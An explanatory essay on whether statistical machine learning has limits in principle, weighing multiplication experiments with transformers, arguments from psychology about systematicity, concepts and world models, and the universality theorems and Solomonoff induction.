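# Is there a limit in principle to what statistical machine learning can learn?

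## What counts as a limit in principle

Statistical machine learning means fitting a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to data so that the model predicts well on new cases. Most of it today uses neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, with anywhere from a few hundred parameters to many billions. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this method can do everything human intelligence does. Many psychologists and linguists hold that thought depends on conceptual structure, meaning mental representations such as concepts, variables, rules and causal models that a person can combine and reuse in new situations. They hold that no amount of exposure to statistical patterns will produce this structure. Their opponents answer that no theorem rules out human-level ability, and that earlier forecasts of failure have often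 been wrong.

A limit in principle is a barrier that more data, more computing power or ordinary engineering within the same approach cannot remove. Many of the mistakes machine-learning systems make are not due to limits of this kind, and much of the dispute comes from treating different kinds of inability as the same.

The two camps go back to the start of the field. In symbolic AI, programmers wrote facts and rules in readable form, and a program searched through their consequences. The Logic Theorist of 1955–56 proved theorems of elementary logic this way, and the medical program MYCIN later diagnosed blood infections using about 450 rules. Neural networks descend from a 1943 model of nerve cells by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts and from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, which learned from examples. A 1969 book of theorems on what perceptrons cannot compute helped discourage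 funders, and symbolic programs dominated until enthusiasm faded because the rules took so much labour to write and the resulting programs were brittle. Networks with several layers returned in the 1980s. Jerry Fodor, Steven Pinker and others objected that these networks abandoned the central idea of cognitive science, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols in something like a language of thought. Critics now raise similar objections to the much larger networks that have dominated vision, speech recognition and translation since 2012. What we should expect from AI depends on who is right. If there is a limit in principle, larger models will stall short of human ability until somebody builds in the missing structure, but otherwise a failure this year is only weak evidence about next year's models.

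### How current systems learn

Training usually starts from random parameters. The model makes predictions on some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. Calculus then gives the direction in which to change each parameter to lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in that direction and repeats the process, often millions of times. Because it works by small local improvements, it can settle at a local optimum, where no small change lowers the loss, even when a far better setting exists.

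A model generalises if it is right about cases outside its training data. Generalisation within the training distribution means being right about new cases from the same source as the training data, such as other four-digit products for a network trained on some four-digit products. Generalisation beyond the distribution means being right about cases that differ systematically from the training data, such as ten-digit products for the same network. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that a certain way of encoding positions let networks trained on five-digit sums solve 15-digit sums, but that the same method failed for multiplication.

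The networks in that experiment were transformers, the design behind most current language systems. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or a few digits) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's list a weighted mixture of the lists at earlier positions, with weights that depend on the content. A small network then transforms each list separately. The transformer uses the final list to predict the next token, and the program appends that token to the input and runs all the layers again. A large language model is a big transformer trained by gradient descent to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text.

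A model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Chain of thought gets around this by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer. Each step adds another pass through the layers and leaves a written result that later passes can use. In a small demonstration in *Large Language Models* (2026), a model was asked for three products, each of a two-digit and a three-digit number. It got one right when it answered directly (for 299 × 89 it gave 26,911 instead of 26,611) and all three when the prompt contained a worked method. Three products are too few to prove much, but the improvement is typical.

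In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task without a correct text to imitate. A program or a person scores the attempts, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, in *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) had a small language model make eight attempts at each task, rewarded finished replies that quoted the exact result from an attached arithmetic module, and penalised needless calls to the module.

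### One multiplication, five kinds of failure

Multiplying long numbers makes a good test case, because the right answer is never in doubt and every schoolchild learns a procedure for it. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the procedure as

sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

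cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) divided by 10, rounded down

where cₖ is the k-th digit of the product and rₖ the carry into the next column. For 12 × 34 the columns sum to 8, 10 and 3; the 10 leaves a 0 and carries 1, and the product is 408. A digit in the middle of a long product depends on many digits of both factors and on every carry to its right.

Someone who says that a transformer cannot multiply may mean that no setting of its parameters computes products. That is a claim about expressivity, which mathematicians can prove or refute. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, studied transformers with a fixed number of layers that output the product directly, with no intermediate steps. If every internal number has only a small, fixed number of bits, the network's width has to grow faster than any polynomial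 in the length of the factors. The proof uses a result from circuit theory, because networks whose width grows only polynomially can compute no more than a class of shallow circuits that provably cannot tell whether most of their input bits are 1, and a device that multiplies could be adapted to do that. This limit disappears once the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which for 100,000 tokens the paper equates with ordinary 32-bit numbers. A width proportional to the square of the number of digits is then enough. But a suitable setting of the parameters can exist without any training procedure finding it.

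A different objection is that the data do not determine the answer. A puzzle in Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016) gives three lines in which 1 and 4 make 5, 2 and 5 make 12, and 3 and 6 make 21. If the rule is to multiply the first number by one more than the second, the answer to the final line is 96; if it is to add the two numbers to the previous result, the answer is 40. Both rules fit the three given lines. In the same way, a table of products of up to five digits fits the school procedure, but it also fits a rule that agrees with that procedure up to five digits and returns zero for anything longer. Only an inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well, can decide between them. For multiplication, a few longer examples can supply the missing information. Jelassi's team added between 10 and 50 of them to a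 training set of five-digit by three-digit products, and the networks generalised to 35-digit by three-digit products.

The same gap arises when checking a finished model. Mohsenvand proves that where each step of a computation depends on the earlier steps, as in chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model is correct, because for any such set one can construct a model that passes every test and errs on some longer problem. This is a limit on certification, since a model can be right about every product without anyone being able to establish that by sampling.

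Some problems have answers that the data fully determine but that would take impossibly long to compute. Factoring the product of two very large primes seems to be one. The product determines both primes, but nobody knows a method that would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Multiplication is much easier, since two 20-digit numbers need only 400 products of single digits. A limit of this kind applies equally to people, symbolic programs and neural networks, so it hardly counts against statistical learning in particular. It is also different from a limit on how much computation a model is allowed. When Mohsenvand asked language models for sums of 1,000-digit numbers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on 17 of 20, and the obvious thing to try there is a higher limit.

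Most reported failures reflect the shortcomings of a current architecture or training method rather than a limit in principle. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer network did no better. Training quickly got the outer digits right, but the loss on the middle digits stopped falling, as one would expect in a local optimum. The researchers then gave the two-layer network the same problems with the working written out, including partial products and running sums, and deleted eight tokens of the working at each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The network reached 100% accuracy. It reached 99% when they instead left out the working and added a term to the loss that rewarded tracking the running sum of each column. The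 architecture was the same throughout, so the original failure was not due to a lack of expressivity. Both remedies, however, came from people who already knew how multiplication works.

Finally, a system may get correct results by a method people don't use. The successful network of Bai and colleagues stores products of pairs of digits and retrieves them later, much as a pupil does on paper. But it represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one face and the odd ones on the other. Traces of something similar may show up in errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, had five small language models answer 16,991 multiplications with no working. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one. Chance would give about 44%, and nothing in the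 school procedure protects parity in this way. Models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such effect, so the finding is evidence about one family of networks rather than about statistical learning in general.

Mohsenvand tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 31 October 2026 with reasoning switched on. All three got all 120 products right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Bai and colleagues warn that commercial models that multiply well may be calling a tool, though a calculator is unlikely to have got the long sums wrong. These results fit poorly with the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), which says arithmetic has exposed "fundamental limits" and attributes the trouble to rule-of-thumb strategies and limited numerical precision. Engineers can change both the strategies, which are a product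 of training, and the precision, which is a matter of expressivity.

### The argument from psychology

A psychologically based theory is an account of what intelligence requires that its author has inferred from how human minds seem to work. Arguments for a limit that start from such a theory tend to share a form:

1. Intelligence requires X.
2. Statistical learners cannot acquire X.
3. So statistical learners cannot be intelligent.

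X might be concepts, rules with variables, or causal models, depending on the author. The conclusion follows if X means the same thing in both premises and "cannot" is strong enough. For a limit in principle, the second premise must be that no parameters would implement X, that no obtainable data would single it out, or that finding it would take infeasible computation. The evidence often shows only that some network lacked X after some training. For example, networks failed to learn four-digit multiplication until researchers changed the training.

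One reply is to deny that the task requires X, since people using X to do it doesn't show that X is necessary. For example, one network represents digits as points on a prism and still multiplies correctly, so the human way of multiplying isn't the only way. This is only a small counterexample, because multiplication has a checkable answer. For an open-ended task such as understanding a story, it is harder to say what doing it without X would look like.

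Alternatively, one can show that X can be learned. In the same network, gradient descent produced the stored partial products, which are the kind of reusable intermediate structure that a critic might have thought out of reach. The critic can reply that the training data already spelled out the partial products. People will continue to dispute how much of X a learner finds for itself and how much its teachers supply through the data.

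The last option is to accept that a bare statistical learner lacks X and add it. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, laid out the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The training target was the correct next state of the grid. Training used numbers of two to six bits and took 15 seconds. Applied repeatedly, the learned step gave the right product for every pair of numbers tested, up to 4,096 bits. Five other networks, including transformers, had the same grid and training. They learned the single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer numbers when they had to repeat it, so the helpful data layout also needed a suitable architecture.

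Mohsenvand adds structure from outside the network, using conventional code that keeps the calculation on a sheet and shows a small language model three cells at a time. The model fills in the digits and carries. Only 2,446 different views can occur, and the model is right on all of them, so the system multiplies numbers of any length without error as long as the code is correct. Systems that join a neural network to explicit symbols, rules or search in this way are called neurosymbolic.

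Adding X concedes the second premise for the original learner and narrows the conclusion to learners without X. Many critics would accept that narrower conclusion, since they have asked for such additions all along. Whether the addition still counts as ordinary engineering within the same approach depends on how general it is. Chain of thought helps with thousands of tasks without changing the learning method, whereas a grid of partial products helps with multiplication, and a person who already understood multiplication had to design it.

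## The case that intelligence needs concepts and rules

Most people who want concepts and rules added to machine learning came to that view by studying human minds, and their claims differ in strength. Some argue that a certain kind of network cannot learn a certain thing. Others think that it could but probably won't, or that it will need far more data than a person does. Only the claim that a network cannot learn something directly supports a limit in principle.

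### Systematicity and the language of thought

In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the project of explaining thought with neural networks. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that the project failed as a theory of the mind because it could not explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker has gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals don't have them either, so that an animal that can be taught to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also be taught to choose the reverse.

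Their explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. If English allows any sentence made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then anyone who knows the rule can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". The parts must also keep roughly the same meaning from one thought to the next, which philosophers call compositionality. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same relation each time. The language-of-thought hypothesis is the view that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like mental representations.

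In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, one node stands for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", but the labels are only there for human readers. Nothing inside either node ties it to the other, so a network could have one without the other. A network could also infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying that he and one other person went, or he and three others, but not he and two others. A designer could always include the missing nodes, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this stipulates what a theory of the mind ought to explain. They argue that there would still have to be a mechanism in nature that produces only systematic minds, and the only one they know of is a symbol system.

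Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network would be systematic only by luck unless something else constrained it to be. They don't rule out systematic networks, since they accept that a network can implement a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn draw the contrast with symbol systems too sharply. A grammar could have one list of phrases for subjects and a separate list for objects. It would be just as symbolic, but it could produce "John loves the girl" without being able to produce "the girl loves John." They cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never pass through a stage of treating subject and object phrases differently, but having symbols doesn't by itself guarantee this. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also disputed Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of networks. They objected that connectionists had tried many times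 to build structured representations, so the two sides could not be divided over whether to use structure.

A connectionist might answer by building a systematic network. Fodor and Pylyshyn have a second argument against this reply, which *Systematicity redux*, by the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, states as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of how the mind is organised. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is only an account of how the language of thought is implemented, not an alternative to it.

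The dilemma is a serious one for psychologists, but it does little to show a limit on what machines can learn, because in the second case the network is systematic. An engineer would count a network that had taught itself to implement a symbol system as a success. The dilemma doesn't settle whether gradient descent will find such an implementation or somebody has to wire it in, and whether there is a limit in principle depends on the answer.

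Paul Smolensky, one of the leading connectionists of the time, tried to avoid both sides of the dilemma. He first denied that the parts of a thought keep a fixed meaning. On his account, the representation of coffee in "can with coffee" differs from the one in "man with coffee", and the two share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that resemblance is too weak to support reasoning. "Slower than" and "furrier than" are alike in being transitive, but no conclusion about turtles and Ferraris follows from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris".

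In 1990 Smolensky offered a more exact proposal, the tensor product. Gary Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, explains it with a small example. Let the list 110 stand for John and 011 for the role of agent, the one who does the loving. Multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second gives a grid with rows 011, 011 and 000, which represents John as agent. To extend the example to a whole thought, let 101 stand for the girl and 100 for the role of the one who is loved. Their grid has rows 100, 000 and 100. Adding the two grids gives 111, 011 and 100, which represents "John loves the girl". Multiplying each row of this grid by the agent list, number by number, and adding up the products shows who does the loving. The result is 2, 2, 0, which is John's list doubled. Doing the same with the other role's list gives 101, the girl. "The girl loves John" produces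 a different grid from the same four lists.

Every unit in the grid helps represent both people, and no single unit stands for John. Smolensky could therefore say that his network had structured thoughts without storing separate symbols as a conventional program does, and that symbolic rules described its behaviour only approximately. Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a pattern are not really present in it the way words are present in a sentence, so they cannot cause the next thought. They added that a network that can form one grid need not be able to form the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among half a dozen proposed as meeting the challenge, and says it is generally unclear whether they did. Marcus objects more narrowly that a tensor product only records which value goes with which role, and that a system needs further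 machinery to use the record. Even so, the example shows that a list of numbers can hold a structured thought, with the parts recoverable.

The language-of-thought hypothesis went out of fashion but has returned with more experimental support. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) describe it through six properties of mental representations that they expect to occur together. The representations have discrete parts, and these parts keep their identity whatever role they fill. They also have predicates with arguments, logical operators such as "not" and "or", and abstract content, and they can be used in many kinds of inference. The evidence comes from studies of vision, infants, animals, and the quick, automatic reasoning of adults. For example, people can forget the colour of an object they have seen while remembering its orientation, which suggests that memory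 stores the two separately.

All of this evidence is about existing minds. It supports the claim that human intelligence uses conceptual structure, perhaps more of it and in simpler tasks than connectionists expected. It doesn't show that a different kind of intelligence would need the same structure, and it has little bearing on what gradient descent can produce. None of the three authors makes a claim of impossibility that would settle either question.

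### Copying numbers that end in 1

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who studied under Pinker, makes the only argument in this group that proves something impossible. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained networks with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units to copy a row of ten binary digits. When he trained them on all 1,024 possible rows, they copied every row correctly. He then trained them only on even numbers, which in binary always end in 0, and tested them on odd numbers. A person who sees 1010 go to 1010 and 0100 go to 0100 expects 1111 to go to 1111. The networks copied the other digits and put 0 at the end. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

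The reason is in the training equations. Call the activation of a hidden unit h, the actual value of an output unit o and its target value t. After each example, training changes the weight on the connection between the two units by

change = learning rate × error × h

error = (t − o) × o × (1 − o)

Both o and h lie between 0 and 1. For the last output unit, the target t is 0 in every training example, so the error is always negative and every weight leading into the unit falls every time. With a learning rate of 0.5, an output of 0.6 and a hidden activation of 0.8, the change is 0.5 × (−0.144) × 0.8, or about −0.058. If the third output unit had the same values and a target of 1, its weight would rise by about 0.038. Some training examples do raise the third unit's weights in this way, but the last unit can't benefit from those increases because its equations contain no term for any other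 unit's target.

The input units have a similar problem. Training changes each weight leading out of an input unit in proportion to that unit's activation. The last input is 0 throughout training, so its outgoing weights keep their random initial values, and when that input is finally 1, its effect on the rest of the network is arbitrary. The output units share a hidden layer, and training the first nine can improve it. But the last output unit still has to learn its own weights from that layer, and every training example teaches it to output 0.

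More data of the same kind doesn't help. In a version with words, Marcus trained a network to complete sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", with a separate unit for each word. It did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", and by the same equations, training on 999 words would not have prepared it for the thousandth. Training a unit on another task doesn't help either. Marcus trained a network to copy all ten digits and then, using even numbers only, to reverse them. It did not extend reversal to odd numbers, although it had handled a 1 in the last place many times when copying.

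Weight sharing removes the problem. One weight, w, serves every position, so each output digit is w times the corresponding input digit. Every 1 in the training data, whatever its position, moves w towards 1. Once w is 1, the network copies all ten positions, including the one where it has never seen a 1. Marcus discusses a version in which a single input and output unit slides along the row one digit at a time, and he agrees that it copies anything. In his view, however, the sliding mechanism is a symbolic program that applies the same step to each digit, so the network implements a rule rather than replacing it, which is the second horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

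Marcus points out that the more rigid design also has a drawback. A network that gives each variable a single unit, with a straight-line relation between input and output, can learn to copy or double any number after very few examples. But it can learn only straight-line relations, so it could never learn a telephone book, in which the names have no regular relation to the numbers. A network with many separately trained units can memorise the telephone book but won't extend copying to a new unit. People can do both. Marcus wants a system that keeps variables apart from their values, attaches any value to any variable, applies the same operation whatever the value is, and can extract such operations from examples.

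He says that the networks make no mistake in logic. In the training data the last digit is never 1, so it is reasonable to predict that it never will be, though people generalise differently. The networks and people differ in inductive bias. To show that the human bias appears early, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and attended longer to those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to those that kept it, such as "wo fe wo". The result is good evidence that infants generalise beyond the syllables they have heard, but weaker evidence that they do so by a rule. It doesn't show whether the ability is inborn or learned in the first seven months.

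The claim is one of impossibility, and it is correct for the networks it covers. It concerns learnability, because weights suitable for copying exist but training doesn't find them. Those networks share no weights across positions, however, and weight sharing is ordinary engineering, so the limit belongs to their design rather than to statistical learning. The proof doesn't apply as it stands to the transformer, which uses the same parameters at every position and usually breaks an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces. Marcus nevertheless argues in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the weakness persists. Convolution, the form of weight sharing common in image recognition, lets a network recognise a circle in a corner where it has never seen one, but he considers this a solution for only one class of problems. He treats networks' need for large amounts of data, the ease with which people can fool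 them and their poor transfer to new situations as extensions of the copying failure, which is a conjecture based on experiments. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he concedes that nobody has formally proved limits on deep learning as a whole, and rests his case on what he calls "strong suggestive evidence".

### Percepts and concepts

Sarah Constantin argued in a 2017 blog post that a learner must settle what counts as a man before it can assign a probability to a general rule such as "all men are mortal", which covers men whom nobody has observed. If the data are images of 64 by 64 pixels, "men" might be a region in the space of all such images. That region is useless if the next camera produces images of 128 by 128 pixels, yet the learner should still be thinking about the same men. Constantin calls a cluster of data points that are similar by some measure a percept,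 and uses "concept" for something that still behaves properly when the raw data change.

Constantin thinks that nobody knows how to implement concepts in machine learning. A neural network is a simplified form of a more general kind of probabilistic model. She argues that if researchers can't handle statements about "all men" in the general kind, they can't handle them in the simplified kind either, although she allows that the simplified case may be easier. Anyone who expects existing methods to reach general intelligence must therefore believe that networks will work out how to represent objects on their own, without their designers understanding how. Constantin doubts this, because she thinks image recognition succeeded partly because the designers already knew a good deal about images, such as that they are mostly smooth. She compares hoping to get intelligence out of very large networks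 to hoping to cure cancer by piling up biological data.

Her claim is explicitly about improbability. She does not consider human-level AI impossible, but expects that reaching it within a century or so would take a conceptual breakthrough comparable to the invention of neural networks.

The argument depends on how far designers must understand what their networks learn, and the multiplication experiments give some support to each side. The successful network arranged its digits on a prism that nobody had designed, but it learned to multiply only after people who understood multiplication changed its training, roughly as Constantin would have predicted. Her comparison with drug research is suggestive at most, since a network, unlike a drug programme, gets immediate feedback on every prediction.

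The distinction suggests a test, which is to change the raw data while leaving the things in the world alone and see whether the learner copes. Marcus describes an experiment that comes close. DeepMind, an AI company, had trained a network to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A widely watched video credited the network with realising that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at another company, Vicarious, took a more efficient successor to that system and changed the game slightly, moving the paddle to a different height or placing a wall in the middle of the screen, and the system failed. Marcus concludes that it had never had the concept of a wall, only responses fitted to particular arrangements on the screen. That seems right for a network trained on one unvarying layout, but the experiment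 doesn't address whether training on many layouts would produce a network that copes better with such changes.

### Causal models and world models

A human beginner at such a game already knows a lot. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2017) tries to list what that knowledge consists of. Two ingredients appear in infancy. Intuitive physics includes the expectation that objects persist and don't pass through one another, and intuitive psychology includes the expectation that other people have goals and beliefs. The others concern how people learn. People build new concepts out of old ones, which is compositionality again. They form causal models, which represent how the data came about, so they can work out what would happen if something were different. They also learn to learn, so experience with one task speeds up the next.

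Handwriting shows how these ingredients work together. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can usually recognise others and write new ones. Lake and his colleagues suggest that the person forms a causal model of the letter, in which a few familiar pen strokes produce it, and knows from other alphabets how strokes tend to vary. A network that only sorts images into classes has no model of pen strokes and must learn the variation from many examples.

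Their best-known comparison uses another video game, Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes. DeepMind's network trained for the equivalent of about 924 hours and still played badly, while the people it was compared with had practised for about two hours. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas the network would need retraining.

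This is mainly a claim that neural networks learn inefficiently. Lake and his colleagues leave open whether the ingredients are inborn or learned, and they expect neural networks to be able to incorporate them. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the human players had spent their whole lives among moving objects, and many had played other games, while the network began with random parameters. Marcus makes the same point about efficiency with an invented word. If a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, you know immediately whether you have one. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. That complaint no longer fits language models, which can use a definition given in the prompt.

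He also concedes that in a world with infinite data and infinite computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. If so, whether statistical learning has a limit depends on how quickly its need for data grows. Needing a hundred times as much experience as a person is inefficient but sets no limit in principle, whereas a need that multiplies with every new way in which a situation can vary would soon be impossible to meet. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues raised this worry about convolutional networks in 2017, in a passage that Marcus quotes. Such networks have built-in tolerance for shifts in position, but to handle other changes of viewpoint they need either more feature detectors or more labelled examples, and both grow exponentially with the number of kinds of change. If a network had to see ten settings of each kind of change in every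 combination, two kinds would require 100 examples and six kinds a million. But this calculation assumes that the network can't learn about each kind of change separately and combine the results, which is the ability in dispute.

In recent years Marcus has recast his case in terms of world models, which are internal representations of how a situation is arranged and how it changes. In a 2025 essay he argued that language models lack stable world models that they can keep up to date, and pointed to their illegal moves in chess. By January 2026 he was making the point against Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, who had left Meta to build systems based on world models. LeCun's design, called JEPA, trains a network to predict a compressed description of something it hasn't seen, such as the next moments of a video, from a description of what it has seen. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly)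 for LeCun*, Marcus welcomes the aim but thinks the result is one more opaque network. He maintains that a world model must hold "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" of who and what exists, where and when things happen, and what causes what, and he wants neurosymbolic systems to supply it. He says LeCun's approach will "likely fall short", so here too he claims only that success is unlikely.

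The argument depends mostly on the word "explicit". If a world model must by definition consist of explicit entries that a program can look up, then an ordinary neural network lacks one, and no experiment is needed to show it. But that definition makes it harder to argue that intelligence requires a world model. People catch balls and judge whether a pile of plates will fall without being able to state the physics they rely on, and Marcus himself wrote in 2018 that nobody yet knows how the brain implements variables or attaches values to them. The brain's knowledge may lie in connection strengths that are as hard to read as those of a neural network.

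Marcus has another reason for wanting explicit knowledge that doesn't depend on psychology. He thinks a system needs facts it can retrieve directly if it is to avoid hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. This argument is about what would make a machine trustworthy, so someone could accept it and still think that a network without explicit knowledge might be intelligent, as a clever person with an unreliable memory is.

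## The case that statistical learning has no barrier in principle

People who see no barrier think the word "statistical" misleads critics about what a network can learn, because the word describes how it learns. Training rewards a model for predicting its data well, whatever method the model uses. If the data come from a process that follows rules, the best way to predict them may be to carry out those rules.

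Sums in ordinary text are a simple example. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, so a table of a million such sums from the training text will almost never contain the next one, and a model that has only the table must guess. The usual loss for a language model is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If each digit is a token and the model gives all ten digits equal probability, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, on every digit of the answer. A model that adds column by column needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and its loss on a new sum is close to zero. When most sums appear only once in the training text, the table doesn't help during training either, so adding gives a lower loss than using the table, even though nobody has specified the rules of addition.

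Gradient descent sometimes finds a procedure of this kind. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do addition in which totals wrap round to 0 after 112, as the hours on a 24-hour clock do after 23. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on others. After much more training, its errors on the others fell suddenly to almost zero. The researchers examined the network's internal workings and found that it was turning numbers into rotations around a circle and combining the rotations.

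It is less clear what happens with text in general. One commenter on Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* argued that people on the internet reason, form hypotheses and analyse experiments, so the simplest program that predicts their writing would plausibly reproduce their reasoning. Skalse, an AI safety researcher, replied that a network might instead learn a huge collection of simple rules of thumb that together produce convincing text. Many people once wrongly thought that a program would need human-like strategy to play chess well. Rules of thumb fail at once on ten-digit sums, but they could help a model a great deal in writing an essay. The sums therefore show that a statistical training signal can favour a rule over a table, but not how often a network will learn the rule.

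### What the universality theorems guarantee

The universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in different versions in 1988 and 1989, is about expressivity. Take any continuous function on a closed, bounded region of inputs, and any margin of error, however small. Some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin everywhere in the region. The network computes

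N(x) = sum of cᵢ × σ(wᵢx + bᵢ) over all hidden units

where the c, w and b are parameters and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Almost any such function will do as long as it is not a polynomial.

With the common choice of σ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, each hidden unit adds one bend to a line. Ten units can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight pieces, with an error of at most 0.0025. A hundred units reduce the error a hundredfold. The theorem does not cover inputs outside the region. The last piece of the ten-unit network continues with a slope of 1.9, so for x = 10 the network gives 18.1 instead of 100.

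The theorem doesn't specify how large the network must be, and for some functions the number of units needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It also doesn't establish how much data would determine the parameters, or whether gradient descent would find them. In the case of Marcus's copying network, weights that copied every row existed, but training on even numbers never reached them. The theorem does refute the claim that there are continuous relationships between inputs and outputs that no neural network could represent, but few of the critics claim that.

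In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for sequences of 0s and 1s. It considers every program that a general-purpose computer could run and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that this is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. To predict the next bit, the predictor keeps the programs whose output begins with the data so far, and compares the total weight of those that continue with a 1 against the total weight of those that continue with a 0. Suppose only two programs were left, a 10-bit program that continues with 1 and a 13-bit program that continues with 0. The 10-bit program would have 8 times the weight of the other, so the predictor would give 1 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit were 0, the predictor would discard the 10-bit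 program.

Now suppose that the data come from some computable source, which may involve chance. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit number t is 1, given the earlier bits, and mₜ the probability that the ideal predictor gives. Solomonoff's bound, in the form used by Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, is

expected sum over all t of (mₜ − μₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. Strictly, there is also a constant that doesn't depend on how long the sequence is. The proof starts from the fact that the source's own program is among those considered, with a weight of about 2^−K. The predictor therefore gives any data at least about 2^−K times their true probability. Taking logarithms, its total loss exceeds that of someone who knows the source by at most K ln 2 on average. At each step the squared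 error is at most half of the expected excess loss, and adding up the steps gives the bound.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average the predictor will make fewer than 35,000 errors of 0.1 or more, even if the sequence never ends. When a k-bit program generates the sequence deterministically, the predictor's error probabilities add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*). Someone who always bets on the more likely bit is wrong only when the error probability is at least one half, which limits the mistakes to about 1.4k, the figure in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

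This is the best theoretical argument against a barrier. The ideal predictor begins with no concepts of objects or people, only a preference for short programs. But programs can contain variables, rules and simulations of causes and effects, which is the structure that critics say prediction can't supply. If such structure generated the data, feedback on predictions is enough to identify it, or at least something that predicts equally well. *A Philosophical Treatise* argues that every physical system we know of is computable, in which case the result covers human behaviour too.

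Nobody can build this predictor, because calculating its probabilities exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print something that begins with the data. Some programs run for ever without printing anything further, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all programs that never finish. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight to a total when the right output appeared. The total would rise towards the correct value, but nobody could ever tell how far below it the total still was.

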